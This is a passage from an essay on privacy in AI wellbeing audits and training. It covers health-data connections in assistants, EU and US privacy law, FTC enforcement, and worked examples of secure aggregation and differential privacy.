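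Removing a partner as a trusted contact could be the riskiest step. According to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*, contacts can receive a notice that they have lost the role. The page lists several possible reasons, including removal by the user, and a suspicious partner would easily guess that one. People who decline the role get more privacy. According to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, the user learns only that the person is unable to take the role at this time, and the user can't invite that person again. Someone who has already accepted has to write to customer support to leave, which can take up to a week.

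A developer could similarly hide a user's decision to remove an informant by regularly dropping some informants at random and telling all informants in advance that it does this. A partner who was removed couldn't then be sure that the user was responsible. The developer should also never tell informants how the user rated her own wellbeing or how often she uses the assistant. These measures lower the risk, but they can't protect a user whose partner reads her phone.

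### Assistants connected to health data

Assistants can now read the records needed to check self-reports against sleep or activity. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 23, 2026) announced that adult users in the United States could connect Apple Health and their medical records. The company promised not to train its foundation models on these data or on conversations that used them, regardless of the user's training setting. By default, ChatGPT asked permission before using the data in a reply.

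By late November the terms were looser. Under OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the synced data are still excluded from training, but OpenAI may use conversations that refer to those data if the user's general model-improvement setting allows it. The default permission is now "Allow low-risk actions". Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026) reported the same training terms when the feature reached Android phones.

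Suppose a user asks why she is so tired, and ChatGPT replies that her average sleep has fallen from 7.1 to 5.8 hours since she changed jobs. OpenAI doesn't train on her sleep record, but it can train on the reply, including both figures, if the training setting is on. If she disconnects Apple Health, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days but keeps the conversation until she deletes it.

OpenAI's documents also conflict. Its *Health Privacy Notice* (June 29, 2026) states that the company doesn't use such conversations by default to improve its foundation models. It also allows a limited number of staff and contractors to see health data to improve model safety, unless the user has opted out.

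On a plain reading, these terms rule out using synced sleep records as a reward, because that would be training. An audit is less clear. It involves no training, but the notice doesn't list measuring users' wellbeing among OpenAI's purposes for using the data.

In January, OpenAI still kept health conversations in a separate space, and a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Record that the separation from ChatGPT's other memories had to be "airtight". In July, OpenAI let ChatGPT use the health data in any conversation, with the user's permission. OpenAI's stated reason was that more than 70% of early testers' health conversations had taken place outside the separate space.

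Other companies offer similar connections. MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026) reported in January that paying users in the United States could share movement and sleep data with Anthropic's assistant, and that Anthropic had said it wouldn't train on health data. Neowin's *Claude can now read your health data and give you personalized insights* adds that Anthropic hadn't specified whether it would process the data for purposes such as safety monitoring or debugging. Google's health coach uses its Gemini models with the user's health metrics and goals, and optionally her location.

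### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits companies from processing data about physical or mental health unless one of a few exceptions applies. The obvious exception for a wellbeing check is explicit consent, which the user can withdraw at any time. The Court of Justice has extended this protection to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, so bedtimes that a company collects to estimate depression would probably count as health data. It is less clear whether a rating of life satisfaction would count, since people can be dissatisfied with their lives without being ill.

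A user's consent doesn't give the company a legal basis for processing data about her friends. If a friend's late calls appear in her log, the company needs a separate legal basis for processing his data, and in principle it has to inform him. Informing all such people is hard to do without contacting everyone she phones.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Estimating happiness from smiles would count, but analyzing typed messages would not. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it is legal but counts as high-risk, and whoever uses it has to inform the people exposed to it. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December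 2027.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, binds doctors and insurers but generally not consumer apps. A lawyer at the privacy group EPIC warns in its *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that medical records lose HIPAA's protection when a user shares them with ChatGPT. She adds that OpenAI is then bound only by its own promises, which it can change at any time.

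Washington's My Health My Data Act covers information that identifies a person's physical or mental health status, including what a company infers from other data. A company needs consent to collect more of this information than the requested service requires, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some of the data users provide may fall under this law and a similar one in Nevada. Under the Washington law, an assistant could look at a sleep record to answer a question about sleep, but using it for a wellbeing audit would probably require separate consent.

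The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act when a company breaks its promises. BetterHelp, an online therapy service, promised to keep users' health information private but shared some of it with Facebook and other companies for advertising, and in 2023 it agreed to pay $7.8 million. In 2022, the FTC made the company behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, delete algorithms built on data it had collected illegally. A developer that trained an assistant on wellbeing data without valid consent could likewise have to delete the model. The FTC has also warned companies against quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of old data, although enforcement comes after the fact.

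### Learning the average without seeing the answers

A developer can limit what it learns about each person by processing data on the phone. In an audit that uses location entropy, for example, the phone can calculate the entropy, send only that number and delete the coordinates. But the developer then can't go back to the raw data if the calculation turns out to be wrong, and a fall in entropy from 0.73 to 0.20 still shows that the user has almost stopped going out. Keeping data on the phone also doesn't protect the user from a partner who knows the passcode.

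Secure aggregation hides even that one number. Each pair of phones shares a random number, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose Ana's life satisfaction has risen by 2 points, Ben's hasn't changed and Carla's has fallen by 1. Ana's and Ben's phones share the number 17, Ana's and Carla's share 5, and Ben's and Carla's share 8.

Ana sends 2 + 17 + 5 = 24

Ben sends 0 − 17 + 8 = −9

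Carla sends −1 − 5 − 8 = −14

The company adds these up and gets 1, the correct total, without learning how any of the three is doing. Real systems draw the random numbers from a huge range, so each message looks like noise, and they can still recover the total when a phone drops out.

An exact total can still give someone away. If the company knows the total for 1,000 users and the total for the same users without Ana, it can subtract one from the other to get her answer. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the result. It guarantees that one person's data can hardly change the probability of any outcome. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's data, and M the noisy calculation. For every set of outcomes A,

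P(M(D) in A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in A)

A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) gives a stronger privacy guarantee. With ε = 1, changing one person's answer can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely.

The usual way to achieve this for an average is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its scale, which is also the average size of the noise, is

b = Δ / ε

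where Δ is the most that one person's answer can change the result. On a scale from 0 to 10, one user can change the average of 1,000 ratings by at most 10/1,000, or 0.01 points. With ε = 1 the noise scale is then 0.01 points, which is far too small to matter. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, chance differences between samples of 1,000 already give the average a standard error of 0.06. For a single user Δ is 10, so the noise scale is 10 points, as large as the whole range of possible ratings.

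Differential privacy therefore adds almost no error to an audit of 1,000 users but makes one person's rating useless. It also limits how finely a developer can divide the results, because the noise scale for a subgroup of 20 users is 0.5 points, which is larger than many real effects. Repeated publication weakens the guarantee too. If the company publishes twelve monthly averages and wants to keep the total ε at 1, it can simply give each month one twelfth of the total, but this raises the monthly noise scale for 1,000 users from 0.01 to 0.12 points.

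These figures apply when users trust whoever adds the noise to the average. If each phone instead adds noise with a scale of 10 before sending its rating, users don't have to trust anyone, but the average of 1,000 ratings is about 32 times noisier. Matching the original precision would take a million users, which only the largest providers could recruit.

Informants complicate the differential privacy guarantee because each report concerns two people. If ε = 1 protects each person's data separately, a user and her informant whose answers both enter the average have only the protection of ε = 2 as a pair. Their combined data can then change the probability of any result by a factor of up to 7.4 instead of 2.7. A developer can restore the original guarantee by counting the user and her informant as one unit when calculating the noise.

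A wellbeing reward is harder to protect than an audit because training has to connect each score with the conversations before it. Adding 10 points of noise to every user's score would leave almost nothing to learn from. Developers can instead limit how much each user's data can change the model and add noise to the combined change. This makes it hard to extract one person's data from the finished model, but the company, or a system it controls, still has to process each user's score together with their conversations.

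### Testing the reply to the privacy objection

Anderson and colleagues want outcome signals to be opt-in, minimal and protective of privacy. An audit could come close to that if volunteers and their informants answered a short questionnaire before and after, their phones masked the answers, and the company saw only a noisy average for each group.

Keeping data collection minimal is harder when wellbeing is used as a reward, because the company needs scores for as long as training continues. Anderson and colleagues also want the wellbeing mode to notice patterns such as growing distress, disrupted sleep or dependence on the assistant. The assistant can't do this from averages, because it has to recognize the pattern in an individual user. It could look for signs in conversations instead of using data from a watch, but it would still have to track the user over weeks.

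Letting users opt in to the check doesn't protect people who appear in their calls or recordings without being asked. The simplest way to protect them is to leave out call logs and audio. This would probably lose little useful information, since neither call logs nor automatic analysis of recordings has tracked wellbeing well. Informants provide better evidence, and they can refuse to take part.

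Anderson and colleagues point out that nobody audits training for engagement. That is a good reason to start auditing it, but users gain no privacy if a company collects wellbeing data on top of everything it already has. Their consent also gives them little protection if the terms can change afterward. If a user connected her health data to ChatGPT in July, she did so while OpenAI excluded from training every conversation that used the data. Before a company applies looser terms to people like her, it should ask them again and treat silence as a refusal.
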